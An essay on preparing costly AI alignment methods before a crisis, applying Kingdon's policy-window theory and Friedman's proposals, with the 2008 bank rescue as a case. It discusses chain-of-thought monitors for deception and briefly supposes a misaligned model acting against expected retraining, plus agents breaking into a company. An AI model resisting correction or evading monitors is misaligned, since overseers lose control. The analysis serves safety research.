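# Policy windows and the "ideas lying around" argument for preparing costly alignment methods

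## The argument for building costly alignment methods before a crisis

Some people who work on AI safety want researchers to finish, test and document expensive alignment methods now, while no developer would use them, because they think a crisis may one day make companies and governments briefly willing to pay for whatever is ready. The argument draws on the political scientist John Kingdon's idea of policy windows, limited periods in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. It also draws on the economist Milton Friedman's claim that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Both were writing about public policy, so the argument needs some adjustment to apply to engineering methods.

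### Alignment techniques and what they cost

An alignment technique is a method of building, training or checking an AI system so that it does what its developers and users intend. The best known is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers readily adopted it because it also made chatbots more useful. Other techniques bring customers no visible benefit and carry an alignment tax, which is the extra money, computing or time a safer method needs, or the performance it loses, compared with the ordinary one.

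There are two ways to measure the alignment tax. The first compares the costs of two equally capable systems. If the ordinary system costs $K$ and the safer one costs $K'$, the tax is $K'/K - 1$, so a safer system at 1.1 times the price carries a tax of 10 percent. The second measures how much worse the safer system performs on the same budget. A costly alignment technique is one whose tax is high enough that developers do not adopt it in normal conditions. Whether a technique is costly therefore depends partly on the developer, since a company well ahead of its rivals might accept a tax that a company in a close race would refuse.

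An extreme case comes from OpenAI. In an ordinary "dense" language model, nearly all the weights, the model's adjustable values, are nonzero. Each artificial neuron therefore takes part in many unrelated computations, and researchers cannot easily tell which part of the model does what. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they then deleted every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuit was roughly 16 times smaller than the equivalent circuit in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

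One circuit was small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another detected whether the model was inside a nested list by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers inferred that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar capability. Predicting a failure from the mechanism before anyone has seen it is a large part of what safety researchers want from looking inside a model.

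Training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times more computing than a dense model of comparable capability. Some of that is because the method is immature, and Gao and colleagues list improvements they expect to help. Much of it comes from the hardware. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuitry for this delivers about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else, and weights scattered among zeros can't make use of the faster circuitry. Gao and colleagues conclude that training a frontier model (one among the most capable of its day) this way will be infeasible.

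They suggest cheaper uses instead. Researchers could study a series of sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They could also connect a sparse model to an existing dense one through translation layers, called bridges, and cover only a narrow, important set of behaviours such as deception. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has since added some further support for the benefit of sparsity. It reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can each be explained individually, which does not hold for dense models.

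Reasoning models already write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can monitor those steps for signs of cheating or deception, which carries a much smaller alignment tax. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations of how well this works. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers.

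To measure what developers would give up for easier monitoring, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared them at matched capability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could replace a larger one that reasoned briefly, and the monitor could follow the smaller model better. The swap uses more compute whenever the model answers and slightly reduces capability. OpenAI calls both losses the "monitorability tax". The measurement is rough because OpenAI trained each model only once, tested capability only on mathematics, science and coding, and did not count the user's extra waiting time. Still, a developer could make the swap soon after deciding to, by choosing a different model and reasoning setting.

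### Windows, warning shots and the shelf

A focusing event is a sudden, visible, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. Kingdon introduced the term and the political scientist Thomas Birkland developed it. The AI equivalent is a warning shot, an incident serious enough to alarm decision-makers but not catastrophic. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it more narrowly as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". The broader definition also includes the misuse of an obedient system, which could frighten a government just as much. Commenters on the post have since cited the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face as an example.

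Neither kind of event guarantees a policy window, and a window can open without either. A 2025 LessWrong post treated crises as central to policy change, but one reader objected that the second Trump administration was making many changes from outside the accepted range of opinion without a crisis.

A method is shelf-ready when its developers have tested it, estimated its cost and documented it well enough for adoption soon after a decision. Its lead time, $L$, is the time it still needs when a policy window opens. If the window has length $W$, adoption requires roughly $L \le W$, and preparation reduces $L$ in advance. A prepared method also has a shelf life, the period for which it keeps working as AI systems change. Methods that depend on readable reasoning are an obvious concern. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*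 that new training practices or model architectures could remove the chance to monitor a model's reasoning. They propose that developers track whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. OpenAI is also concerned that larger models may do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads text will miss it.

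### Who has made the argument

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, a 2025 forum post, is the fullest statement of the argument for an AI safety audience. It tries to explain why officials and congressional staff in Washington are easy to meet, and many agree in principle with worries about AI, yet nothing happens. The post argues that they are waiting for a crisis to bring the issue up, and that they regard pushing earlier as pointless or even harmful. It recommends that advocates publish their predictions and proposals beforehand and drop the pitches that are not good enough. When a suitable crisis comes, they can then point out that they foresaw it and produce "a binder of policy proposals". The author puts the strength of Friedman's claim at about 90 percent, and quibbles only with the idea that nothing except a crisis ever brings real change.

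*Preparing for a warning shot* addresses a prior question, whether AI will give any warning at all. Early writers on the subject, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, tended to expect that a misaligned system would seem fine until it was too late to stop. If they were right, preparing for a crisis would be useless. The post gives two reasons to doubt them. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expects its goals to change may make a clumsy early attempt. A system that is very good at some tasks and poor at others may also overestimate itself and fail in public. The post claims, with moderate confidence, only that warning shots have a non-trivial probability. Some advocates go further and would plan mainly around an AI disaster, because they expect patient coalition-building to be too slow.

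These writers chiefly want laws and rules prepared in advance, and they expect a warning shot to make pauses, deployment restrictions and mandatory oversight discussable. A legislature can pass a prepared text within weeks and leave the details to an agency. Whoever adopts an alignment technique has to make it work on the models in use at the time, with staff who understand it and enough computing power to run it. The adopter will often be a company answering to investors. Applying the argument to engineering methods therefore needs its own defence.

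### The five premises

Put in terms of engineering, the argument runs as follows.

1. Developers will not pay for the method in normal times.
2. A crisis will raise what developers, or governments, are willing to pay.
3. The window is shorter than the time needed to develop the method.
4. Decision-makers choose from what already exists.
5. What they choose lasts.

Premises 1 and 3 give the reason to start early. If developers would adopt costly methods today, no crisis would be needed, and if the window were long, researchers could wait for it to open before starting. The other three premises determine whether early work is useful.

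It is plausible that developers would be reluctant to adopt alignment methods that need much more computing, but this is hard to measure. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, a 2022 forum post, describes a hypothetical trick that solves alignment but adds 10 percent to the computing needed for training. The industry could adopt it, ignore it, or promise to use it once models became dangerous and then misjudge the moment. The post clearly implies that one of the last two would happen. This thought experiment is not evidence about real companies, but if adoption is doubtful with a 10 percent increase, it is hopeless with a hundredfold one. OpenAI, by contrast, says that accepting its own monitorability tax may become necessary as models improve and the stakes of deployment rise. That would be gradual adoption without a crisis, so premise 1 may be false for techniques with overheads this small.

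The 2022 post also raises the more awkward question of what will have changed later if safety researchers cannot persuade developers now. Premise 2 is the answer, and it has some support. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, has said that much stronger action might be warranted given stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail to write workable rules (quoted in *Preparing for a warning shot*). The 2008 financial crisis shows how sharply willingness to pay can rise. *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* estimates that the rescue programme Congress passed three weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed was about ten times larger than a rescue of Lehman would have been.

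There is also reason to doubt that a crisis would automatically prompt a response. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, the author cites a study of how sceptics of AI risk would react to a run of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. The sceptics' estimate of the danger rose only from 0.10 percent to 0.25 percent. This does not refute the premise, because politicians may respond to public fear without changing their own estimates.

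The argument depends on how much a crisis raises the cost developers will accept, as well as on whether it does. Suppose a developer will normally accept a cost of up to $a$ times the ordinary one, and in a crisis up to $b$ times. Then the argument applies only to techniques that cost between $a$ and $b$ times the ordinary amount, because cheaper ones would be adopted anyway and more expensive ones would not be adopted even in a crisis. Of the two published examples, the monitorability tax may fall below this range, and training a whole frontier model with sparse weights almost certainly lies above it, since no plausible scare would make a company multiply its computing bill by a hundred. A sparse model bridged to a dense one and trained only to expose deception might fall inside. Advocates of preparation seldom say which techniques they think are in this range, although the choice of what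 to build depends on it.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by the political will behind them. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, and US government action one to three years. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead of two to nine months over competitors. With hardly any political will, a small team inside the company would work with limited computing. A crisis that moved a developer up one or two levels would make costly methods feasible, but one that left it near the bottom would mostly help methods that a handful of people can run.

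*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* cites laws that passed quickly after a crisis as evidence that policy windows are short. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's security powers, in the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, long before any investigation had finished. Nobody could invent and test a new way of training AI models in a month. But these cases show only how quickly the first law passed, and a window may stay open for further laws long afterward. Premise 3 depends on how long the whole window lasts.

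The post quotes Timothy Geithner, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2008: "Plan beats no plan." It adds that the winning plan need not have much to do with the crisis, and gives the reforms of American drug regulation after the thalidomide disaster as an example. This helps advocates of an alignment technique, since they can propose it even if it would not have prevented the incident. As one reader of the post pointed out, it also helps everyone else who has a plan. Some of those plans will be cheaper and look equally decisive to a frightened executive. Being ready gets a method considered, but premise 4 does not show that the method would then beat a cheaper rival.

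The advocates' case is weakest on whether the measures would last. The post's own example, the pandemic relief that brought the United States close to a universal basic income, lasted several months. Companies may be worse than legislatures at keeping such measures in place. A statute normally stays in force until somebody repeals it, whereas a developer that adopts a costly training method for one model must decide again for the next, perhaps within the year, as memory of the incident fades and competitors keep releasing models. The monitorability tax also recurs every time the model answers a question.

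## Kingdon's theory of policy windows and the tests a proposal must pass

The claims that policy windows are short and that decision-makers choose from existing proposals come largely from Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which examines why officials in Washington take up some subjects and not others. His findings support preparing early, but they also suggest that an expensive proposal may not survive until a window opens.

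### The interviews and the garbage can

Kingdon studied health and transport policy through 247 interviews, held in four rounds between 1976 and 1979, and 23 case studies of subjects that had become prominent or had failed to. He asked congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists, journalists and academics which subjects were taking up their time and why. Mucciaroni, in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, describes these as panel interviews, so Kingdon went back to some of the same people and could see their concerns change. The study is good evidence of how insiders understood their work, but it covers one national government in one decade, and Kingdon did not measure how long windows lasted.

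Kingdon started from the "garbage can" model of decision-making, which Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972 with universities as their main example. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, list the conditions the model assumes. People are short of time and unsure what they want, they don't fully understand how their organisation gets its results, and they drift in and out of decisions. Under these conditions, members throw problems and favourite answers into each decision as if into a bin, and the outcome depends on what is in it at the time. Cohen, March and Olsen wrote of "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Because the model covers organisations in general, it might describe a company as well as a government.

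### Three streams and the people who join them

Cohen, March and Olsen had described four streams: problems, solutions, participants and occasions for making choices. Kingdon regrouped them into three, and political scientists now call his theory the multiple streams framework. Each stream is a set of activities that runs largely on its own schedule.

In the problem stream, officials decide which of many bad conditions deserve action. A change in a familiar number often prompts them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, point out that unemployment attracts little notice where it is always 10 percent, but does when it jumps from 6 to 10 percent. Bad reports about an existing programme or a focusing event can also prompt officials. One plane crash with four casualties may never become a public issue, but five crashes of the same aircraft with 200 casualties each would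 look like a crisis. Kingdon thought that even a major event might not hold officials' attention unless it strengthened a worry they already had.

In the policy stream, researchers, budget analysts, and congressional and interest-group staff draft, criticise and combine proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. Some proposals began as answers to a different problem, and others exist mainly to justify an agency's work.

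The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration, pressure from organised interests, and what Kingdon called the national mood. By "national mood" he meant the climate of opinion as politicians perceive it, which may differ from poll results.

Coupling means joining a problem, a solution and a political opening. The person who does this is usually a policy entrepreneur, someone inside or outside government who invests time and reputation in getting a particular solution adopted. Problems or politics alone can bring a subject to officials' attention, but Kingdon found that it rarely stays up for decision for long without a workable proposal.

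One of Kingdon's cases shows the sequence. In 1965 Congress created Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for elderly and poor Americans, and by 1970 their rising cost worried the Nixon administration. Paul Ellwood, a Minneapolis physician, favoured prepaid group practice, in which patients pay a fixed fee in advance and doctors gain nothing by adding treatments. Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health company, had offered such a plan to the public since the 1940s. The administration wanted a health initiative of its own, preferably one that relied on competition instead of regulation. Ellwood presented the old idea to federal health officials under a new name, the health maintenance organisation, and they took it up. In 1973 Congress passed a law to support such organisations.

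This example fits the case for preparation, since the solution was older than the problem and came with a working model. But the solution also promised to save money. National health insurance, another of Kingdon's cases, had a longer history of drafts and hearings, and Jimmy Carter endorsed it in his 1976 campaign. It still failed, partly because his administration was trying to hold down spending and inflation.

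### How windows open and close

A window can open because of a problem or because of politics. When a problem opens it, officials look for a solution. When an election opens it, the new officials often arrive with solutions and look for problems that would justify them. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, associate problem windows with unpredictable events, such as disasters, and political windows with scheduled ones, such as elections.

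That pairing is only a tendency. Cairney and Zahariadis mention coups and the assassination of a prominent politician, which open political windows without notice. Their example of a predictable window is the annual budget. Kingdon also pointed to laws that expire on a fixed date, because Congress must return to the subject whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Anyone preparing a method can treat a scheduled window as a deadline. To be ready for an accident, they have to finish early and then keep the method working for an unknown length of time, so it matters more how long the method stays usable. They can also expect more competition after an accident. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, the process is fairly orderly in recurring windows, but after a catastrophe many groups rush to get their own issue dealt with first. The September 11 attacks gave openings to people concerned with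 airport security, national defence and civil liberties. Hurricane Katrina did the same for those concerned with poverty, race, ecological damage and the federal emergency services. Neither event determined which proposal officials would consider.

Kingdon gave five reasons why windows close. Decision-makers may believe they have dealt with the problem. They may have tried, failed, and become unwilling to put in more effort. The event that opened the window may fade from view, or the people who cared about it may leave their posts. There may also be no alternative to adopt. Commons Library's *Resources assessing and opening policy windows*, a guide for campaigners, gives much the same list.

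Preparation directly addresses one reason windows close, the lack of an alternative. The Commons Library words this reason as "no single alternative emerges", which would also cover a crisis in which several proposals are finished but their supporters don't agree on one. Researchers who each promote a different alignment technique could lose a window this way.

The first reason is more troubling for advocates of costly methods. Kingdon observed that an action can end interest in a subject for some time even if it does not solve the problem. A cheap measure that arrives early can therefore block a better one that is also ready but takes longer to argue for.

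### Softening up

When a window opens, Kingdon wrote, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". This is mainly because specialists need a long time to get used to an idea before they accept it, a process he called softening up. Advocates float the idea, give speeches, have allies introduce bills that will not pass, and amend the draft in response to complaints. New proposals come more often from recombining familiar elements than from wholly new thought. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, says major proposals need years or decades.

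By Kingdon's standard, most of the relevant specialists should have read the "ideas lying around", objected to them and seen the objections answered before a crisis. The binder of proposals that *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* recommends would therefore not be ready if its intended readers first saw it during the crisis. For an alignment technique, the specialists would presumably include the engineers who would have to run it, the officials who might require it and other safety researchers.

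Kingdon also gave a reason to prepare that does not depend on a crisis. Officials prefer not to dwell on problems they can't solve, so knowing that a solution exists can draw their attention to a problem. A working alignment method might therefore help to open a policy window, as well as being ready for adoption when one opens.

Some scholars doubt that softening up is necessary. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose theory of punctuated equilibrium describes long periods of stable policy broken by sudden large changes, think that radical proposals can succeed quickly when a decision moves to a body less committed to existing policy. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, treat this as a different kind of change that Kingdon's account describes less well. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, a crisis that takes a decision away from its usual specialists could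 help an unfamiliar method, whether it is good or bad.

### Which proposals survive

Kingdon compared the policy stream to the primeval soup in which life began. Many ideas circulate in it, and most disappear. He found that the ideas that survived tended to meet five criteria.

Technical feasibility is whether a proposal would work in practice. Some writers apply this test more strictly than others. Hudson, in *Technical Feasibility*, quotes a definition by Michael Jones and colleagues under which it is enough that people could possibly create or implement the proposal, while Cairney and Zahariadis ask whether people can implement it easily with current technology. A half-finished alignment method could pass the first test and fail the second. Within Britain's privatisation programme, Zahariadis found that technical feasibility was less of an obstacle for telecommunications than for the railways.

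The second criterion is fit with the specialists' values, and the third is tolerable cost. The fourth is whether the public, or the part of it that matters for the decision, would accept the proposal, and the fifth is whether elected politicians are likely to be receptive. Specialists judge the last two in advance and drop or alter ideas that they expect voters and politicians to refuse, so a proposal can fail before any politician has considered it.

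The cost criterion makes it harder to prepare costly alignment techniques. Even if a crisis raises what decision-makers will pay, specialists in Kingdon's account begin judging cost years before the window opens, when nobody is willing to pay. Supporters of an expensive idea tend to lose interest, and Kingdon found that concern about cost often led to scaled-down versions. Cairney and Zahariadis conclude that, other things being equal, proposals needing fewer new resources appeal to more people.

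Their review includes a case in which preparation worked with a small investment of $100,000. Daniel Henstra studied a policy entrepreneur who kept municipal emergency planning on the agenda and then used a near-emergency to obtain policy change.

A funder that does not need the specialists' approval, such as a charity or a government research agency, could pay to keep an expensive method alive until a crisis, but this would not make engineers or officials willing to use it. Policy entrepreneurs can also use what Zahariadis calls salami tactics, dividing a large proposal into parts and winning agreement to one at a time. This may be possible for bridged sparse models, since a developer could begin with a single behaviour.

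*Straightening the three streams* (2015), by Nicole Herweg, Christian Huss and Reimut Zohlnhöfer, extends Kingdon's theory with the exception to these tests that best matches the advocates' hopes. It proposes that governing parties will support an unpopular or heavily contested measure if they think they would lose the next election by leaving the problem alone. Cairney and Zahariadis describe such cases as rare. A warning shot would therefore have to threaten politicians' own positions, or whatever the equivalent is for a company's executives, before they would accept a high alignment tax.

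### Agenda windows and decision windows

Kingdon set out to explain how a subject reaches the point of decision, and said less about what happens next. Herweg, Huss and Zohlnhöfer divide the process into two windows, each with its own coupling. An agenda window opens when a problem or a political change gives an entrepreneur the chance to attach a proposal to it. If the entrepreneur succeeds, the result is a worked-out proposal, typically a bill. A decision window then opens, in which the bill's supporters try to win a majority for it.

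The second coupling needs different people. An academic or lobbyist can get an idea into a draft, but someone with a formal position, such as a minister or party leader, has to collect the votes. That person can offer concessions, package the measure with others, or manipulate how colleagues see it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) also separates the two phases and recommends different strategies depending on the problem, the policy and the political context.

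The distinction affects how much time a method's builders have. They need enough evidence to get the method into a proposal while the agenda window is open, but they may have more time during negotiations to finish the engineering. How long they would have is uncertain, and emergency legislation can compress both windows into a few weeks.

Concessions are riskier for a technique than for most laws. A tax at half the proposed rate still raises revenue, but a developer that applied half of a training method might get none of the benefit. Anyone documenting a costly technique in advance would do well to state which parts negotiators can remove and which parts the rest depends on.

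### How political scientists have used the theory

Kingdon's framework is widely cited but much less often applied in a meaningful way. In *A River Runs Through It*, Michael Jones and colleagues (2016) found 311 meaningful applications among 1,933 works published since 2000 that cited it. The applications covered at least 65 countries, and 132 dealt with the United States. DeLeo and colleagues updated the count for 2014 to 2022 and found 334 applications among 3,459 articles. Of these, 261 used the theory to explain a case and 73 combined it with other theories. The yearly number of applications rose from 19 to 59, and health was the most common subject, at 27 percent.

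These totals show that researchers in many countries have found the vocabulary useful. They are weak evidence that the theory is correct, because analysts use the same words to mean different things. Jones and colleagues complained that this inconsistency had held back the theory's development.

Cairney and Jones examined 41 studies, drawn mainly from Zahariadis's list of promising examples. Their lower standard required researchers to show a full knowledge of Kingdon's concepts before applying them, and their higher standard required researchers to connect their findings with the wider theory of policymaking. Few studies met the higher standard and some missed the lower, although the list represented the better work. They blame the low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and write a publishable case study without a codebook or a hypothesis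 to test.

The better studies also found that the theory fits some cases poorly. The idea of separate streams suits Washington, where power is spread among many people. In a study of Texas schools, Scott Robinson and Warren Eller found that the same people raised the problems and supplied the solutions. Geoffrey Dudley writes that the Mayor of London helped to define road congestion as a problem, promoted an established solution and held the office that could act on it. Cairney says that Kingdon's entrepreneurs resemble surfers waiting for a wave, but that in small systems they can sometimes move the water themselves. Waiting for a crisis is less necessary where one person can define a problem, promote a solution and act on it.

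Xufeng Zhu's work on China describes a case in which failing one of Kingdon's tests, technical feasibility, helped a proposal. The proposal was politically acceptable, but the bureaucracy could not carry it out through its routine procedures, and this attracted the strong outside attention needed to change established rules. Cairney and Zahariadis treat this as a single case, and it is weak evidence that unworkable proposals do well in general.

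### Whether anyone could prove it wrong

The most serious complaint about Kingdon's theory is that it can be made to fit any outcome. If officials adopted a policy, a believer can say that a window was open and somebody joined the streams, and if they did not, that the window closed or an entrepreneur lacked skill. Paul Sabatier, a political scientist who developed a rival theory, objected that windows seem to be brought into these accounts after the fact to explain the outcome. Mucciaroni similarly argued that the model labels the parts of the process without explaining them, and that it accounts better for when an agenda changes than for why. *John W. Kingdon*, a handbook chapter on the book, calls coupling and the window potentially its most theoretically difficult parts.

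Cairney and Zahariadis accept much of this. They agree that policy windows draw the most criticism for vagueness, and that scholars have not fully explained how to tell that a window has opened. They suggest describing windows by their duration and their size, meaning how many people an event affects and how much damage it does. They also offer five propositions for researchers to test, paraphrased below in simpler words.

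1. People are more likely to treat a condition as a problem when something they value changes suddenly, when many people suffer, when the case sets a precedent, or when a focusing event occurs.
2. Whether a proposal is available depends on its technical feasibility, its fit with specialists' values, and their acceptance of its budget.
3. Politicians are more receptive to proposals that they regard as their own, that suit the national mood, and that powerful groups do not strongly oppose.
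4. Entrepreneurs are more likely to succeed if they persist, have access to people in power, and build lasting coalitions.
5. A subject is more likely to reach the top of the agenda if a skilled entrepreneur shows, while a window is open, that an existing solution already well received by specialists would solve the problem.

Under the second proposition, a proposal is available only if its budget is acceptable. A tested and fully documented alignment technique that engineers regard as absurdly expensive is therefore not yet available. The fifth proposition is close to the argument for early preparation, but it concerns reaching the agenda, and a proposal can reach the agenda without being adopted.

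These propositions improve on the metaphor because evidence could count against them, but only if researchers identify windows without looking at what officials adopted. That is easy for elections and budgets. For disasters, researchers would need some other sign, such as news coverage or the number of legislative hearings, and would have to include the crises in which nothing passed. They could then compare proposals that specialists had accepted beforehand with ones drafted afterwards. If the late drafts reached the agenda as often as the prepared ones, the fifth proposition would be wrong.

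## Friedman's claim and what became of his own proposals

Friedman's version of the argument is much shorter than Kingdon's and isn't based on interviews or case studies. But he published his own proposals on known dates, and most of them were followed by a crisis of some kind, so his record can serve as a rough test of it.

### The passage in its context

Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, argued that political freedom depends on competitive capitalism, and listed fourteen US government activities that he thought nobody could justify. He added the remark about crises only in a preface to the 1982 reissue. People often quote it without that context, and the United Nations Development Programme dates it to 1962. The remark would have been a prediction in 1962, but by 1982 the United States had ended conscription and let the dollar float, and Friedman was looking back.

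In the preface he considered what use a book like his can be. No major national publication in the United States reviewed the first edition, whereas all of them reviewed *Free to Choose*, which he and his wife Rose published in 1980. He attributed the change in the climate of opinion to experience rather than to his books, and listed the Vietnam War, inflation, high taxes and disappointing reform programmes. Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election overwhelmingly, and Ronald Reagan won in 1980 with essentially the same programme.

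That left two uses for books. One was to give people something to argue about, so that they could persuade themselves over time. The other, which he called more basic, was to keep options open until circumstances forced a change. Three claims follow in quick succession:

1. Only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change.
2. What people do in the crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around".
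3. The job of people like Friedman is to develop alternatives and keep them alive "until the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

The first claim is the hardest to test, because anyone can explain a reform without a visible emergency by saying that people perceived one. It also fits badly with Friedman's own explanation of Reagan's victory, which was sixteen years of disappointment, not a crisis in the usual sense. A reader of *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* named the conservative legal movement and the renewable energy movement as campaigns that shifted opinion slowly and openly. The third claim could be true even if the first is false, because a finished proposal is also useful after an ordinary election.

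Friedman said that inertia affects private arrangements as well as governmental ones, though he thought it was worse in government. His claim therefore covers companies, but the proposals he is known for were all addressed to governments.

### Five proposals and how long they waited

| Proposal | Year proposed | Trigger | Outcome | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floating exchange rates | 1953 | Runs on the dollar, 1971–73 | Adopted in a crisis, after new fixed rates failed | 20 |
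| Volunteer army | 1962 | Vietnam War and the 1968 election | Adopted without a sudden crisis | 11 |
| Negative income tax | 1962 | Recession of 1974–75 | Altered into a tax credit for low-paid workers | 13 for the credit |
| School vouchers | 1955 | No single event | Altered into a small scheme for poor families in one city | 35 |
| Money-growth rule | 1960 | Inflation of 1979 | Never adopted as a rule; a loose version lasted three years | 19 for the loose version |

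Floating exchange rates come closest to Friedman's account. After the Second World War governments fixed their currencies against the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold. Friedman wanted markets to set the rates, and urged this on Richard Nixon in a confidential memo in 1968. Nixon did nothing until August 1971, when other countries' demands for gold forced him to end the promise. Even then, his government preferred new fixed rates, which it negotiated that December. The major currencies floated only after those rates collapsed in early 1973. The crisis made Friedman's idea possible, but governments first tried the alternative closest to what they already had.

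The same crisis also helped wage and price controls, an idea Friedman hated. In his August 1971 announcement, Nixon froze wages and prices. Congress had given him the power to do so a year earlier, and he had said he would not use it.

The volunteer army came about through a slower and more orderly process. During the 1968 campaign, Nixon promised to end conscription, and he then appointed a commission that included Friedman. The commission was divided at first but unanimously recommended a volunteer force in 1970. Congress renewed the draft for two years in 1971 and let it lapse in 1973. The Vietnam War created the demand for change, but the decision depended on an election promise, a study and a scheduled expiry date, all of which people could anticipate.

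This proposal also resembles a costly alignment technique more closely than the other four do, because the government had to raise soldiers' pay to attract recruits. The commission replied that conscription was already just as expensive, and that conscripts bore the cost by serving for less than they would have accepted freely. The higher pay moved that cost into the budget, where it was visible.

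Under a negative income tax, people who earn too little to pay tax receive money instead. In Friedman's 1962 example, a person had a tax-free allowance of $600 and the government paid half of any shortfall, so somebody with no income received $300. In 1969 Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children, set at $1,600 a year for a family of four. The House of Representatives passed it, but the Senate Finance Committee blocked it. Friedman turned against the bill because it left existing welfare programmes in place and weakened the incentive to work. In 1975 Congress passed a scaled-down version of the kind Kingdon described, a small credit for working parents, as part of a tax cut meant to fight the recession. The credit has since grown into a major programme, but it pays nothing to people without earnings, who would have received the most under the original proposal.

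School vouchers, which let parents spend public money at a school of their choice, took the longest to be adopted. Friedman proposed them in a 1955 article that became a chapter of the book. Wisconsin started a scheme in Milwaukee in 1990 for a small number of children from poor families, and Arizona opened a similar programme to all pupils only in 2022.

Friedman's money-growth rule failed even though a crisis gave it an opening. He wanted the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to increase the amount of money in the economy by a fixed percentage every year, whatever the conditions. In October 1979, with inflation above 10 percent, the Fed began controlling bank reserves to slow money growth. Money growth became more erratic, and Friedman denied that the Fed had ever tried his rule. The Fed gave up the approach in 1982. Part of the problem was that new interest-bearing accounts had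 changed how much money people chose to hold, which weakened the link between money and spending on which the rule relied. The rule had become outdated at about the time policymakers were willing to try something like it. Friedman told the *Financial Times* in 2003 that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success.

Even the shortest wait, eleven years, would be long for an alignment technique, which would have to work on AI systems many generations newer than the ones it was designed for.

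### The "Break the Glass" plan

The 2008 bank rescue allows a closer look because officials had written a plan for that crisis a few months earlier. Swagel (2009), a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, recounts the episode in *The Financial Crisis* and admits that readers will inevitably find his account defensive.

When Henry Paulson became Treasury Secretary in 2006, he told his staff to prepare for a financial shock. They worked through possibilities such as a terrorist attack or huge losses at hedge funds, and drew up broad responses. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed over a weekend, and they decided they needed something more specific. Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo and took it through more than a dozen versions. In April Paulson brought both men to show the plan to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, according to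 Bank Director's *Break the Glass*. It had four options:

1. Buy the bad mortgage assets that banks were holding.
2. Insure those assets.
3. Buy stakes in the banks, which would give them more capital, the cushion that absorbs losses.
4. Refinance risky mortgages into loans with a government guarantee.

Swagel and Kashkari envisaged a $500 billion fund, based on an estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. Paulson preferred the first option. Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked on the rescue at the Treasury, explain in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that he opposed almost anything that resembled nationalisation.

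All four options needed a new law, and the Treasury did not ask for one. The economy was still growing, and officials thought Congress would refuse. They also feared that a refusal might set off the collapse they wanted to prevent. Swagel and his colleagues believed they could ask only when Paulson and Bernanke could honestly say that the financial system was about to fail, by which time it might be too late.

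That moment came in mid-September, when Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the Fed rescued the insurer AIG, and investors withdrew about $200 billion from money market funds. On the night of September 17, Treasury and Fed staff worked on options familiar from the spring. The next evening Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for authority to buy bad assets, and on September 20 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal for a $700 billion fund. The House rejected the resulting bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and American share prices fell almost 9 percent that day. An amended version became law on October 3.

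Markets kept falling, and within days the Treasury changed its mind about how to use the money. Jester and colleagues give two reasons. A dollar spent on bad assets buys a dollar of assets, whereas a dollar of new capital lets a bank lend between $8 and $12. Buying assets would also be slow, because the Treasury would have to hold auctions to price more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage-backed security. Treasury staff, regulators and lawyers finished the terms for buying bank shares in four days. On October 13 the heads of the nine largest banks came to the Treasury and accepted the investment. The Treasury allocated $250 billion to the programme.

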